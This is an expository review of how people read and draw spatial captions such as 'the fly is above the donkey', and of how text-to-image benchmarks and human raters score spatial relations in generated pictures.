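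Whether one object "over" another touches it can depend on what the objects are. A tablecloth over a table normally touches it, while a hand over a table may not. Brugman explained this with two senses of "over". Coventry and colleagues suggest instead that people know tablecloths are for covering tables, so the word doesn't need to specify contact.

A listener who hears "above" instead of "on" might infer only that the lower object isn't holding the upper one up; the two could still be touching. "On" usually conveys both contact and support, but Feist found that these were separate factors in how people used 63 spatial terms from 16 languages to describe the same line drawings. Two boxes side by side on a floor, for example, can touch without either supporting the other. To test whether "above" rules out contact or only support, people could be asked to describe a lamp that hangs from the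 ceiling and just brushes the tabletop. If they readily call it "above the table", then "above" rules out support rather than contact.

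## What people draw or place when given the same description

In most of the experiments described so far, a researcher made the picture and other people judged it. People who make the picture themselves must decide many things that raters are never asked about. Someone drawing "the fly is above the donkey" has to decide which direction counts as up, where to put the fly, how big to make the donkey, what angle to show it from and whether to include any ground.

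### Readings, positions and unstated details

Suppose four people draw the fly and a donkey lying on its side, with its back to the right. Ana puts the fly in the air over the donkey's flank. Ben also puts it over the flank, but three times as high. Chloe puts it just beyond the donkey's back. Dev puts the fly exactly where Ana did, but also draws a stable and a sunset.

Ana and Chloe read the caption differently. Ana and Ben read it the same way but chose different positions that fit it, and each would probably accept the other's drawing. Dev's stable has nothing to do with the caption.

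A researcher who lumps these differences together can easily draw the wrong conclusion. Suppose that a share *p* of people choose Chloe's reading, that the average spots for the two readings are a distance *D* apart, and that people typically land a distance *s* from the average spot for their own reading. The overall spread, measured as the average squared distance from everyone's average spot, is then

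*s*² + *p*(1 − *p*)*D*²

With invented values of 7% for *p*, 50 units for *D* and 10 units for *s*, this comes to 100 + 163 = 263. The difference between readings accounts for 62% of the spread, although only 7% of people chose the unusual reading. Someone who saw only the total might conclude that people are vague about where "above" is, even though the other 93% nearly agree.

### Drawing in the fly

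In the fourth experiment of the thesis, Carlson showed students scenes containing a reference object and had them draw the fly to fit the sentence. The results broadly matched the ratings. When gravity and the viewer's orientation gave the same direction but the object's own axes gave another, people overwhelmingly preferred the direction given by gravity and the viewer, both in tasks where they produced something and in tasks where they gave ratings.

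It matters that Carlson supplied the turned object, because most people given only the caption would presumably draw a standing donkey, and nobody could then tell which vertical they had used. Hutchinson and colleagues repeat a similar example from Levelt, "a house with a tree to the left of it". The caption doesn't specify which side of the house we see. If the picture shows the front, the house's own left is on the viewer's right, so the tree can satisfy only one of the two readings. In a drawing from behind, both lefts are on the same side, so nobody can tell which reading the artist used. Free drawings will therefore tend to understate how many people hold a minority reading.

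At the other extreme, Kreager and LaDue asked people to circle one of two printed flies near a donkey on a hill. The circle records only which reading a person chose, and it rules out compromise. If people drew the fly themselves and the slope was gentle, they could put it somewhere between straight up and straight out from the donkey's back, which would roughly satisfy both readings.

### One arrangement out of several

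Longer descriptions can leave the arrangement itself open. Ragni and Knauff (2013), in *A theory and a computational model of spatial reasoning with preferred mental models*, give an example in which a Porsche is to the left of a Dodge and a Ferrari is to the right of the Dodge. Only one order fits. But if the description puts the Ferrari to the right of the Porsche instead, two orders fit:

Porsche, Dodge, Ferrari

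Porsche, Ferrari, Dodge

The description doesn't specify where the Dodge and the Ferrari are relative to each other, although "right of" is unambiguous here and there are no borderline cases.

According to one influential theory, people reason about a description by building a mental model, an internal layout of the things described, and then inspecting it. Rauh, Hagen and colleagues (2005), in *Preferred and Alternative Mental Models in Spatial Reasoning*, found that when several layouts fitted a description, people built only one, which they preferred over the others. In a second experiment, people found it easier to draw conclusions that matched the preferred layout than conclusions that held only in an alternative.

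According to the theory, people prefer the layout that takes the least work to build. For the three cars, they presumably leave the Porsche and the Dodge next to each other and add the Ferrari at the end, rather than squeezing it in between. If everyone does this, they will all draw the same picture, and a researcher could easily conclude that the description requires it.

Picturing one arrangement first could also mislead someone judging whether a picture matches a description. A judge who has pictured the Ferrari at the end may reject a picture with the Ferrari in the middle, even though it fits every statement in the description. "The fly is above the donkey and the bird is above the donkey" could cause the same mistake, because it leaves open whether the fly or the bird is higher. This is a prediction, since Rauh and colleagues studied reasoning rather than picture-checking. A judge who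 can see the picture can at least check each statement against it without first imagining the alternative arrangement.

The mental model people form from a description also seems not to be tied to a viewpoint. In the four experiments in *Spatial Mental Models Derived from Survey and Route Descriptions* (Taylor and Tversky, 1992), people read about an environment either as a tour through it or as a view from overhead, then answered questions and drew maps. On questions that required inference, they were as fast and accurate from the perspective they hadn't read as from the one they had. A drawing always has a viewpoint, so people have to add one when they draw.

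### What a picture has to add

Hutchinson and colleagues argue more generally that words and pictures both give incomplete information about a scene, but leave out different things. A caption can mention a carpet without describing its surface, while a picture of the carpet has to show some surface. An artist therefore has to add details when turning a caption into a picture.

Some of the details people add when drawing are things in the scene that the description leaves out. "A monkey cutting a cake" implies something to cut with, and "a wedding" implies at least two people. Writers leave out whatever they take for granted, such as people wearing clothes. What they take for granted varies with where they live, so drawings of a woman eating breakfast beside her pet could look very different in different countries. Drawings of "a man counting money in a car" could differ in which side the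 steering wheel is on, because that depends on national rules.

The artist also has to make choices about the picture rather than the scene, such as its style, distance and angle. A realistic picture may also imply a particular lens and exposure time. These choices affect how the subject comes across. Film-makers, for example, use a low camera to make a person look powerful. The task itself can also be unclear, since "a painting of a horse" could mean an image in the style of a painting or a picture of a room with a framed painting in it.

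For spatial captions, the choice of camera angle matters most because it can hide the relation the caption describes. *Evaluating the WordsEye Text-to-Scene System*, by Ulinski, Coyne and Hirschberg, includes a scene generated from "The hotdog is next to the chocolate cake in the booth" that was partly hidden because of the camera position. Even if the hot dog is in the right place in three dimensions, the picture can still illustrate the caption badly. A person drawing on paper would probably avoid this mistake without thinking about it.

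When people choose the picture that best illustrates a sentence, they may also respond to style, not just correctness. Ulinski and colleagues had people score how correctly pictures illustrated 209 imaginative sentences, and separately had people vote between a WordsEye scene and an image-search result for each sentence. The image-search result scored better for 42 sentences, but the WordsEye scene still won the vote for 24 of them. Each score and each vote came from only three judgements, so chance explains some of these reversals.

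One ideal for a depiction is that it should leave open exactly what the caption leaves open. If W(T) is the set of possible scenes that fit the text and W(I) is the set that fits the image, the ideal is

W(I) = W(T)

Hutchinson and colleagues suggest ways for an artist to leave some details unspecified, such as blurring the background, using stick figures or turning a person away from the viewer so that the face doesn't need any particular features. But blurring can't put a fly over the donkey's flank on one reading and beyond its back on the other, because the fly would have to appear in both places or in neither.

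Their other suggestion is to produce several pictures that together cover the possibilities:

W(I₁) ∪ W(I₂) ∪ … ∪ W(Iₙ) ≈ W(T)

Drawings that different people make from the same description are a set of possible depictions of it, as are the images a program generates from it. How well the drawings cover the possibilities depends on how much people's habits vary, and for many unstated details they vary little.

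### Who goes on the left

In *Worth a thousand words*, Kaiser asked 62 native speakers of American English to read sentences such as "The triangle tickled the circle" and sketch each one with a mouse or touchpad. The sentences did not specify where either shape was, but participants drew the two shapes side by side in about 98% of the sketches and one above the other in only 2.2%.

People also had habits about which shape they put on the left. Since the 1990s, several research groups have reported that people who draw a sentence like "Tom kicks Bob" often put the agent, the one who acts, on the left. Psychologists call this the spatial agency bias. They describe it mainly for languages written left to right, so it may come from reading direction. If so, it should weaken or reverse among people who read Arabic or Hebrew. Kaiser tested only English speakers, and notes that researchers disagree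 about where the bias comes from and how robust it is.

Kaiser asked whether being the agent is what matters. In "The triangle tickled the circle", the triangle is both the agent and the grammatical subject. Passive sentences such as "The triangle was tickled by the circle" separate the two roles. Sentences with verbs such as "amaze" have no agent, since a triangle can amaze a circle without doing anything.

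People tended to put the subject on the left with verbs like "amaze", whether the sentence was active or passive. With verbs like "tickle", they were more likely to put the agent on the left when it was the subject than when it came at the end of a passive sentence. Being the subject and being the agent both seem to make people more likely to put a shape on the left.

In a second experiment, 80 people read a short request before each sentence, such as "Tell me about the circle". When the next sentence was "The hexagon amazed it", they usually drew the circle on the left, although the hexagon was the subject. Kaiser concludes that people put whatever is most prominent in their minds on the left, and that being an agent is just one way to be prominent.

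A simpler explanation is that people draw things in the order they hear about them, starting on the left. That would explain the effect of the request, which mentioned the circle first, and the effect of the subject, which comes first in an English sentence. It doesn't explain why an agent at the end of a passive sentence was still sometimes drawn on the left, so order can't be the only cause.

Drawings can vary a lot even when people share a reliable habit. If 70% of people put the subject on the left (an invented figure), two randomly chosen drawings would differ 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time, compared with 50% if everyone chose a side at random. The preference for drawing shapes side by side is much stronger. Since 2.2% of drawings don't follow it, two drawings would differ in this respect about 4% of the time.

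These sentences contained no spatial prepositions, but similar habits probably affect drawings of "the fly is next to the donkey", where the fly could be on either side. Even if most people put the fly on the left, the description fits a fly on the right equally well.

### What goes into a bedroom

In *How do visual and conceptual factors predict the composition of typical scene drawings?*, Wang, Duymaz and colleagues (2025) asked many more people to draw from even shorter descriptions. Their 303 participants, in Britain and Germany, made 1,192 drawings of typical rooms, such as a bedroom or a kitchen. The researchers listed the objects in every drawing.

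Everyone who drew a bedroom included a bed, and everyone who drew a living room included a sofa. Agreement dropped quickly beyond those two items. The last column of the table is 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share that Wang and colleagues report.

| Room | Object | Share of drawings | Chance that two drawings differ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bedroom | bed | 100% | 0% |
| Bedroom | pillow | 93% | 13% |
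| Bedroom | window | 74% | 38% |
| Living room | sofa | 100% | 0% |
| Living room | television | 89% | 20% |
| Living room | television stand | 77% | 35% |

These were the three most common objects in each room. Bedrooms contained 8.3 kinds of object on average, ranging from 4 to 13.

Two measures together predicted quite well which objects people would draw, accounting for 81% of the variation in how often they drew the different objects. How often an object appears in a large collection of labelled photographs of the same kind of room accounted for 77% by itself. The other measure, how closely the object's name is related to the room's name according to a language model trained on ordinary text, accounted for 54% by itself. People seem to fill in a room mostly with what they have seen in such rooms, and a little with what the room's name brings to mind.

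The instructions probably made the drawings more alike. Wang and colleagues asked for the most typical room, not the participant's own or an attractive one, so people tried to draw what others would expect. Everyone also drew inside the same perspective grid, which fixed the viewing angle. The object lists record only whether something is present. They count a lamp on the bedside table and a lamp above the bed the same way, so the published counts can't show spatial relations, though the drawings could.

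### Measuring the difference between two drawings

Listing objects works for rooms, but two drawings can contain the same objects and still look very different. Lewis, Balamurugan and colleagues (2021) compared the drawings themselves in *Characterizing Variability in Shared Meaning through Millions of Sketches*. They used sketches from "Quick, Draw!", a Google game in which people have 20 seconds to sketch a word while a program tries to guess it. The game has collected millions of sketches from around the world.

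The researchers needed a formula to approximate human judgement because people could not compare millions of sketches by eye. They took 200 pairs of sketches for each of five words (tree, bread, chair, house and bird) and had people rate each pair's similarity on a seven-point scale, from almost identical to completely different. After excluding participants who failed to notice that two identical drawings were identical, they had ratings from 267 people, with about 13 ratings per pair.

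They began with a measure called the Hausdorff distance, which treats each drawing as a set of points. For every point in drawing A, find the nearest point in drawing B, and keep the largest of these distances:

*d*(A → B) = the largest distance from any point in A to its nearest point in B

Then do the same in the other direction and take the larger result:

H(A, B) = max(*d*(A → B), *d*(B → A))

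The logarithm of this distance accounted for 16% of the variation in people's ratings. A formula combining five measures, including the number and length of the pen strokes, accounted for 28%. Some of the remaining 72% must be noise in the ratings, but the formula clearly leaves out much of what people see.

It would miss even more in a spatial caption. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe drew identical donkeys, but Ana put the fly 20 units over the flank, Ben put it 60 units over the same spot, and Chloe put it 20 units beyond the back.

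Since the donkeys match perfectly, only the flies contribute to the distance. Ben's fly is 60 units from the donkey in Ana's drawing but only 40 from Ana's fly, so its nearest point is 40 units away. Chloe's fly is 20 units from the donkey in Ana's drawing, which is nearer than Ana's fly. In the other direction, Ana's fly is 20 units from the donkey in either drawing. The results are

H(Ana, Ben) = 40

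H(Ana, Chloe) = 20

By this measure, Ana's drawing is closer to Chloe's than to Ben's, even though Ben read the description as she did and Chloe did not. If Ana had also drawn her donkey with an ear that stuck out 50 units further than the others' did, both distances would be 50 and the flies would not affect them.

Lewis and colleagues wanted to compare drawings of single things. For a caption with a preposition, a researcher would do better to mark the fly and the donkey in each drawing and record the fly's direction and distance from the donkey. The researcher could then group the drawings by how people interpreted the preposition and measure how much the fly's position varies within each group.

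Lewis and colleagues applied their formula to 5.76 million sketches of 288 words from 20 countries. Sketches from larger and more densely populated countries varied less, as did sketches of emotionally intense words such as "tornado". Countries that were closer to each other in language, geography and culture produced more similar sketches.

To measure variability within a country, they calculated how different the sketches were in each of 500 pairs per word, then divided the standard deviation of those differences by their mean. This shows how uneven the differences are, not how large. If everyone in a country drew a completely different house, all the pairs might be about equally far apart, and the country would get a low score. The comparison between countries used the average difference instead, so it doesn't have this problem.

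A sketch may also reflect drawing conventions rather than how a person thinks about space. Lewis and colleagues point out that a culture may settle on drawing houses with four windows and a chimney, whatever the real houses look like. They describe earlier experiments in which pairs of people communicated by drawing. A drawing of a rabbit might start with a nose, whiskers and ears, and after several rounds have only the ears. Many people draw the sun in the corner of the page, but that doesn't mean they think of the sun as above and to the left of things.

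### Drawing skill

Some differences between drawings come from poor drawing skill or planning, not from how people interpret the description. Someone who draws the donkey first and makes it too big may have no room left at the top of the page, and put the fly off to one side. A researcher would then record an unusual position for "above" that the artist never intended. Someone who pictures the donkey lying down but can't draw it that way will draw it standing up, which can hide how they read the description.

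Speed makes this worse. "Quick, Draw!" moves on to the next word as soon as the program guesses correctly, so some drawings are left unfinished. Wang and colleagues gave people about four minutes for each room and some time to plan beforehand. Kaiser used circles and triangles because almost anyone can draw them and their positions are easy to record. Carlson's task was even simpler, since participants only had to add a fly.

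Clip art removes the need to draw. In *Bringing Semantics Into Focus Using Visual Abstraction*, Zitnick and Parikh (2013) proposed studying the meaning of pictures through scenes that people assemble from ready-made pieces. They built 1,002 sets of ten scenes, with similar meanings within each set, along with written descriptions. In a longer version of the work, Zitnick, Vedantam and Parikh (2015) show one set that different people made for the same sentence.

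This is close to what a study of spatial captions would need. The computer records the exact position of each piece, so nobody has to identify unclear marks, and differences in position can't come from an unsteady hand.

The drawback is that a fixed set of pieces limits people's choices. Ulinski and colleagues point out that the scenes use 80 objects and show only children playing outside. People can't choose a breed of donkey that isn't in the set, so clip art will underestimate how much drawings differ in unstated details. For "above", that may be an advantage, because the position of the fly is one of the few things people can still vary. But if every donkey in the set is standing up, clip art, like free drawing, won't show whether people place the fly relative to gravity or to the donkey's own axes.

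### How many drawings it would take

Nobody seems to have published a study in which hundreds of people draw the same spatial caption. The closest studies each lack something. Most of Wang and colleagues' participants drew a bedroom, but the prompt, "a typical bedroom", contains no preposition. The clip-art collection has thousands of scenes but only ten in each set. Kaiser divided four versions of each sentence among 62 people, so each exact wording got about 15 sketches.

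Small groups are good enough to find out what most people do. If 93% of people put the fly over the flank of a fallen donkey, ten drawings will almost certainly show it. They are much less use for finding the minority. About 7% of Carlson's students rated the object-centred reading as at least moderately acceptable. Suppose the same share of people would draw it, which is probably generous, since people may accept a picture that they would never draw themselves. The chance that none of *n* people draws it is

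(1 − 0.07)ⁿ

With ten people, there is a 48% chance that none of them draws the reading. A judge who relied on those ten drawings to show what the caption could mean would then wrongly treat the reading as an error. It takes 42 people to have a 95% chance of seeing the reading at least once.

Estimating how common it is takes more. The number of people needed to pin down a share *p* to within a margin *m*, with 95% confidence, is roughly

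*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

Estimating a share of 7% to within three percentage points would take about 280 people, all drawing the same caption with the same fallen donkey. Existing drawing studies can't supply this share or show how far apart people with the same reading put the fly. If the 280 people then judged one another's drawings, the results would also show how many would accept Chloe's fly even though they had put their own somewhere else.

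## How image models are scored on spatial captions

Researchers who compare text-to-image models need thousands of judgments about whether a picture matches its caption, and they mostly get them from a computer program. The program needs an exact rule for "above", which people don't have, so it is bound to accept some pictures that a person would reject and reject some that a person would accept.

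### From picture to pass or fail

VISOR, short for "verifying spatial object relationships", is a simple example that later researchers still compare their own methods with. Gokhale, Palangi and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Spatial Reasoning Abilities of Text-to-Image Generative Models*, combined 80 common kinds of object with "to the left of", "to the right of", "above" and "below" to make 25,280 prompts, such as "a donut above an airplane". Each image model produced four pictures per prompt, and a program scored every picture in the same way:

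1. An object detector, which finds named things in an image and draws a box around each one, searches for both objects. If it doesn't find both, the picture fails.
2. The program takes the centre of each box.
3. It compares the two centres to work out how the objects are arranged.
4. The picture passes if the arrangement matches the preposition in the prompt.

Vertical positions in an image count down from the top edge, so a smaller number means a higher position. If *y*(A) is the vertical position of A's centre, the entire rule for "above" is

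above(A, B) if *y*(A) < *y*(B)

It makes no difference how far A is to the side of B, whether they touch, or which way B is facing.

The best model in the original test, DALL-E 2, passed on 37.9% of its pictures. The detector found both objects in 63.9% of them, and 59.3% of those had the right arrangement. The other models scored between 59% and 66% on arrangement. A model that ignored the preposition would still be right about half the time, because one object's centre is nearly always higher than the other's, so none of the models did much better than guessing. These scores are now out of date.

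### Where the rule and a person differ

Suppose a picture is 1,000 pixels wide and 1,000 high. A standing donkey fills a box from 100 to 500 pixels across and from 450 to 750 pixels down, so its centre is 600 pixels down. A fly is 900 pixels across and 580 down. Since 580 is less than 600, the picture counts as correct for the caption "the fly is above the donkey".

Hardly anyone would agree that the fly is above the donkey, because it is level with the donkey's belly and well off to the right, 88° from straight up. The picture would also pass for "the fly is to the right of the donkey", which is what most people would say.

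*When Do Spatial Plans Help Text-to-Image Generation?* (2026) combines this rule with a stricter one that also measures the gap between the boxes. For "above", the gap is

*g* = (top edge of the lower object − bottom edge of the upper object) / image height

and the picture passes only if *g* is at least 0.05. If the fly's box ends 590 pixels down, *g* is (450 − 590) / 1,000 = −0.14, and the picture fails. The stricter rule isn't meant as a definition of "above". It represents something that users may want but leave unsaid.

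The table applies both rules to the fly and the donkey. The last column is a prediction from the experiments on "above" and "on", since nobody has shown people these pictures.

| Where the fly is | Centres only | Gap of at least 5% | What people would probably say |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beside the donkey's belly, slightly higher than its centre | Pass | Fail | Not above |
| Standing on the donkey's back | Pass | Fail | "On" fits better |
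| Hovering 30 pixels over its back | Pass | Fail | Above |
| Far to the right, 60 pixels higher than its back | Pass | Pass | People disagree |
| Hovering over it in a photograph taken from overhead, but lower on the page | Fail | Fail | Above, if they notice its shadow |

Adding the gap requirement corrects the result for the first picture but makes the rule wrongly reject the third. Neither rule includes sideways distance, which explains much of the disagreement between people. Both rules fail on the overhead photograph because they measure height on the page instead of height in the scene.

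A program can also pass a picture that doesn't contain two separate objects. In a human study that Gokhale and colleagues ran alongside VISOR, raters said that DALL-E 2 merged the objects in 32% of its pictures, for example by drawing an animal as a pattern on something else.

### Multiple-choice questions about longer prompts

Many newer benchmarks replace some or all of the geometry with a vision-language model, a program that answers questions about images. *Everything in Its Place* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, January 2026) introduced SpatialGenEval, which has 1,230 prompts of about 60 words each. Each prompt has ten multiple-choice questions on topics such as position, layout and which object hides another.

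The vision-language model receives the picture and the questions but not the prompt, which would give away the answers. It can choose "None" if no option fits. It answers each question five times, and the picture gets credit only if at least four of the answers are correct.

Seedream 4.0, the best of the 23 image models, scored 62.7% overall, where guessing would give about 20%. It scored 83.8% on cause and effect, 57.2% on position and 33.8% on hidden objects. The position score combines viewer-centred phrases like "to the right of the book" with object-centred ones like "to his left side", so it can't show whether a model does well on one kind and badly on the other.

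The program that answers the questions also makes mistakes. When five people answered the questions for 200 pictures, the program matched them 76.5% of the time on the group of topics that includes position, with each type of answer weighted equally. If it were as likely to mark a correct position wrong as to mark a wrong position correct, an image model that got every position right would score only about 77%. The 57.2% is therefore closer than it looks to the highest score a model could realistically get.

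### The same layout in two wordings

FoR-T2I, from August 2026, separates the two kinds of wording. For *Can Text-to-Image Models Draw from the Right Frame of Reference?*, Gu, Li and colleagues wrote 1,200 pairs of prompts, with both prompts in each pair describing the same layout. For example, if a dog faces the camera and a ball belongs on the right of the picture, one prompt puts the ball to the right of the dog from the camera's view, and the other puts it on the dog's own left.

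The scoring program finds the objects, estimates how far away they are, compares their positions, and uses a vision-language model to check which way the dog is facing. A picture passes only if the position and direction are both correct and no objects are missing or extra.

Across 22 image models, mean accuracy was 26.5% with camera-view wording and 15.4% with object-centred wording. Several models scored close to zero on both, which lowered the averages. The eight closed-source models averaged 50.6% and 29.1%. GPT-Image-2 had the best camera-view score, at 68.2%, but scored 38.2% with object-centred wording. Seedream 5.0 had the best object-centred score, at 44.3%.

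The drop was largest when the reference object's left and right were the reverse of the camera's. These figures cover only whether the object was in the right place:

| The reference object's left and right, compared with the camera's | Camera-view wording | Object-centred wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same side | 66.0% | 60.6% |
| Nearer or farther, or on another axis of the picture | 59.6% | 40.1% |
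| Opposite side | 68.5% | 18.8% |

In the reversed cases where the program found all the objects, 74.1% of the pictures from object-centred prompts had the object on the side of the picture that the prompt literally named. For example, if the prompt said "the dog's own left", the ball was on the left of the picture.

This evidence may be flawed because the program checks position against the direction the dog should face, not the direction it faces in the picture. If a model mistakenly draws the dog facing away from the camera and puts the ball on that dog's own left, the program marks the position wrong.

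The published figures allow a rough check. In the simplest object-centred scenes, Seedream 5.0 got the direction right 79.3% of the time, and both direction and position right 55.1% of the time. So when the direction was right, the position was right in

55.1 / 79.3 ≈ 69%

of pictures. The same calculation for camera-view wording gives 73.1 / 77.5, or about 94%. The difference is still large, so wrongly turned objects can't explain most of it, at least for this model.

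FoR-T2I tests only left, right, front and back, so its results don't show how models would draw a fly above a fallen donkey. Its prompts also specify the intended frame of reference, whereas someone reading "the fly is above the donkey" has to choose one. People would presumably score well above 18.8% on the reversed cases. Some people also confuse left and right, but we don't know how often they would do so here, because nobody has had people draw from the same 1,200 pairs.

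### Checking the program against people

Gu and colleagues had four people check the pictures for 120 of the prompt pairs. The scoring program matched their judgments 87.1% of the time, compared with 65.0% for a vision-language model that scored the pictures by itself.

The kind of mistake matters as well as the number. Of the pictures the full program passed, people accepted 90.2% (its precision). Of the pictures people accepted, the program passed 86.9% (its recall). Dividing recall by precision shows how many pictures the program passes for every one that people pass:

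full program: 86.9 / 90.2 ≈ 0.96

vision-language model alone: 79.6 / 66.1 ≈ 1.20

The full program's mistakes nearly cancel out, so its average scores are more reliable than its score for any one picture. Using the vision-language model alone would give image models scores about 20% higher than people give them.

*GenOlympiad* (October 2026) also found that asking a model directly works poorly. Its full scoring procedure agreed with the majority of three people on 95.3% of 365 questions, while a model that answered directly, without the grounding step, agreed on 68.4% of 117 questions. At least some of these questions have definite answers, such as whether a set of dice adds up to 131, so agreement would probably be lower on whether one object is "above" another.

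*UniGenBench++* (2025) sorted 168 cases in which the vision-language model Gemini disagreed with the majority of five people. Of these, 53.0% involved questions about relations and how the parts of a scene fit together, and another 21.4% involved borderline visual evidence. Without knowing how many questions of each kind there were, we can't tell whether Gemini disagreed with people more often about relations than about other things.

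### When people judge the pictures

Having people judge every picture removes the need for a rule. In *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*, Conwell and Ullman (2022) gave 169 people grids of 18 DALL-E 2 pictures, with the prompt at the top, and asked them to click every picture that matched. The 75 prompts covered 15 relations. Eight were physical, such as "in", "on" and "under", and seven involved an agent, such as "pushing" and "helping".

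On average, people accepted 22.2% of the pictures, and 16.9% of those for physical relations. Acceptance varied widely between prompts that used the same relation. People accepted 87% of the pictures for "a child touching a bowl" but 11% for "a monkey touching an iguana".

*Relations, Negations, and Numbers* (Conwell, Tawiah-Quashie and Ullman, 2024) used the same method and found that DALL-E 3 averaged 45% on physical relations. The researchers dropped relations such as "helping" because people can see them in almost anything. If a robot and a human are holding hands, most people will agree that the robot is helping, but they will also agree that it is hindering if the prompt uses that word.

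DALL-E 3 scored higher on "near" than on "under". Conwell and colleagues point out that an object can be "near" another in any direction, while "under" allows only about a quarter of the circle around it. A model that placed objects close together in random directions would satisfy "near" about four times as often as "under", so a higher score for one preposition doesn't show that the model handles it better.

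"Above" and "below" don't have this problem, because any picture of a cube above a sphere also shows a sphere below a cube. Yet Sim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Generation of Spatial Relations in Text and Image Generative Models*, found that image models scored higher on "above". Ten people rated each picture of simple shapes. Averaged over three models, 30.4% of their ratings for "above" were "completely correct", compared with 15.8% for "below". The study used only eight pictures per model for each word, so a few bad pictures could account for much of the gap. Sim and colleagues suggest that the models had seen "above" more often in training.

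### Ten raters and four pictures

An average of 45% can mean that people agree completely, with everyone accepting the same 45% of the pictures, or that they are almost evenly split, with 45% of people accepting each picture. Telling these cases apart requires the individual votes.

A blogger bet that an image model would soon be able to handle at least three of five awkward prompts, and declared victory after looking at pictures from Google's Imagen. Surge AI had ten people judge the pictures and published their votes in 2022. A clear majority accepted the pictures for only one prompt. The exercise was tiny, and Surge sells human evaluation, so it benefits from showing that one person's opinion isn't enough. The votes still illustrate how one person's judgment can differ from a group's.

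The successful prompt asked for an oil painting of a robot in a factory "looking at a cat wearing ...". One picture got nine votes out of ten, and two others got seven. People who voted against them said the robot wasn't looking at the cat, the place didn't look like a factory, or the picture didn't look like an oil painting. The vote was five to five on a picture meant to show a robot child riding a llama with a bell on its tail. Some people weren't sure that the object was a bell, others that it was attached to the llama, and others that the robot was a child.

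To measure agreement, count how many pairs of raters gave the same answer. Ten raters make 45 pairs:

| Votes for and against | Pairs that agree | Share of the 45 pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9–1 | 36 | 80% |
| 7–3 | 24 | 53% |
| 7–3 | 24 | 53% |
| 5–5 | 20 | 44% |

The average is 57.8%. But people would often agree even if they voted at random. Since 28 of the 40 votes were in favour, or 70%, two random votes would match with probability

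0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58

Fleiss' kappa, the agreement statistic that Mehrabi and colleagues used, measures how far the real agreement is above that level, as a share of how far above it could be:

κ = (0.578 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ −0.01

For these four pictures, the raters agreed no more than they would have by voting at random with a 70% chance of saying yes.

Now suppose we add four pictures that all ten people rejected. (Surge did show its raters several obvious failures, but didn't publish every vote.) All 45 pairs agree on each new picture, so average agreement rises to 78.9%. Only 35% of all votes are now in favour, which makes the random level 54.5%, and

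κ = (0.789 − 0.545) / (1 − 0.545) ≈ 0.54

The raters' answers for the first four pictures are the same, but kappa has risen from about zero to a level researchers usually call moderate. Sim and colleagues reported 0.52 for their ten raters. That figure could come from moderate disagreement about every picture, or from complete agreement about the obvious pictures and near-random votes on the rest. Sim and colleagues also discarded batches from raters who missed more than one in eight control pictures with clear answers. This removes careless raters but may also remove some with unusual standards.

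Kappa is more useful for comparing a program with a person on the same pictures. Sim and colleagues used a version of kappa for two sets of ratings to compare each rater with the most common answer among the others. People averaged 0.483, and the vision-language model GPT-4V scored 0.326. GPT-4V agreed with the other raters clearly less than a typical person did, though people were also far from perfect agreement.

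### What a majority vote hides

Most benchmarks reduce the votes to a majority verdict. If a share *p* of people would accept a picture, the chance that at least two out of three raters accept it is

3*p*² − 2*p*³

and the chance that all three agree is

*p*³ + (1 − *p*)³

| Share of people who would accept the picture | Majority of three accepts it | All three agree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
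| 70% | 78% | 37% |
| 90% | 97% | 73% |

When three people judge a picture and the majority decides, a picture that 30% of people would reject has a 78% chance of being recorded as correct, with no sign that anyone objected. If another three people judged it, there would be a 34% chance that the two groups reached opposite verdicts (2 × 0.78 × 0.22).

In the human study by Gokhale and colleagues, at least two of the three raters always gave the same answer about how the objects were arranged, but all three agreed on only 23% to 48% of the pictures, depending on the image model. Some of this disagreement may come from the form of the question, which let raters tick more than one relation. If one rater ticks only "above" and another ticks both "above" and "left", they may still agree about the picture.

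VISOR scores and human ratings still rank the four image models in the same order. Most disagreements average out over thousands of pictures, so a majority verdict can be good enough for ranking models even when it is a poor guide to whether a particular picture is right.

A majority vote can also combine people who read the prompt differently, without showing that they did. When Surge had 20 people compare Imagen with DALL-E 2 on the robot and the cat, Imagen won slightly, but several people noticed that the hat could belong to either of them. One rater wrote that DALL-E 2 was much better if the robot should be wearing it and Imagen was much better if the cat should, and slightly preferred DALL-E 2 for its style.

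Surge also had people draw one of the prompts, a robot farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball. It published a few of the drawings but no ratings, so we don't know whether human drawings would have won more votes than Imagen's pictures.

### How the question changes the verdict

Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, collected about 108,000 human judgements of pictures from four image models. People rated a picture overall, judged each word of the prompt separately, answered questions about the picture's contents, or chose between two pictures. Spatial relations were one of many skills the prompts covered.

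On one set of about 1,000 prompts, the average scores for two of the models, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

| Format | Imagen | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall rating | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Word by word | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Questions about the contents | 0.84 | 0.76 |

Stable Diffusion has the higher average in two of the three formats and Imagen in the third, although people were looking at the same pictures. Wiles and colleagues warn that averages don't show whether a difference is statistically reliable. Even so, a researcher who used only one format could have named either model as better, depending on the format.

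The word-by-word and question formats generally produced more agreement between raters than the overall rating did. This makes sense if raters weigh mistakes differently. Two people may agree that the fly is in the right place and the donkey is the wrong colour, but disagree about how much the colour should lower the score. For a spatial caption, asking only about the position of the fly would avoid that problem, but raters could still disagree about which way is up.

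Wiles and colleagues also selected "reliable prompts", on which raters mostly agreed in every format. They kept 531 from one set of about 1,000 and 725 from another. The formats gave more consistent rankings on these prompts, but the researchers acknowledge that this selection may remove meaningful prompts. With spatial captions, it would probably remove those with two readings. The scores would then look more reliable because they left out the captions people disagree about.

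Some recent scoring methods go beyond pass or fail. *Think, Plan, Paint* (2026) has a vision-language model rate the layout from 1 to 5, where 5 means every object is correctly placed and 4 means the layout "basically" matches. The scale doesn't distinguish between one object in clearly the wrong place and several objects in slightly doubtful places. *SpatialGuard* (2026) gives partial credit when a picture satisfies only some parts of a compound relation.

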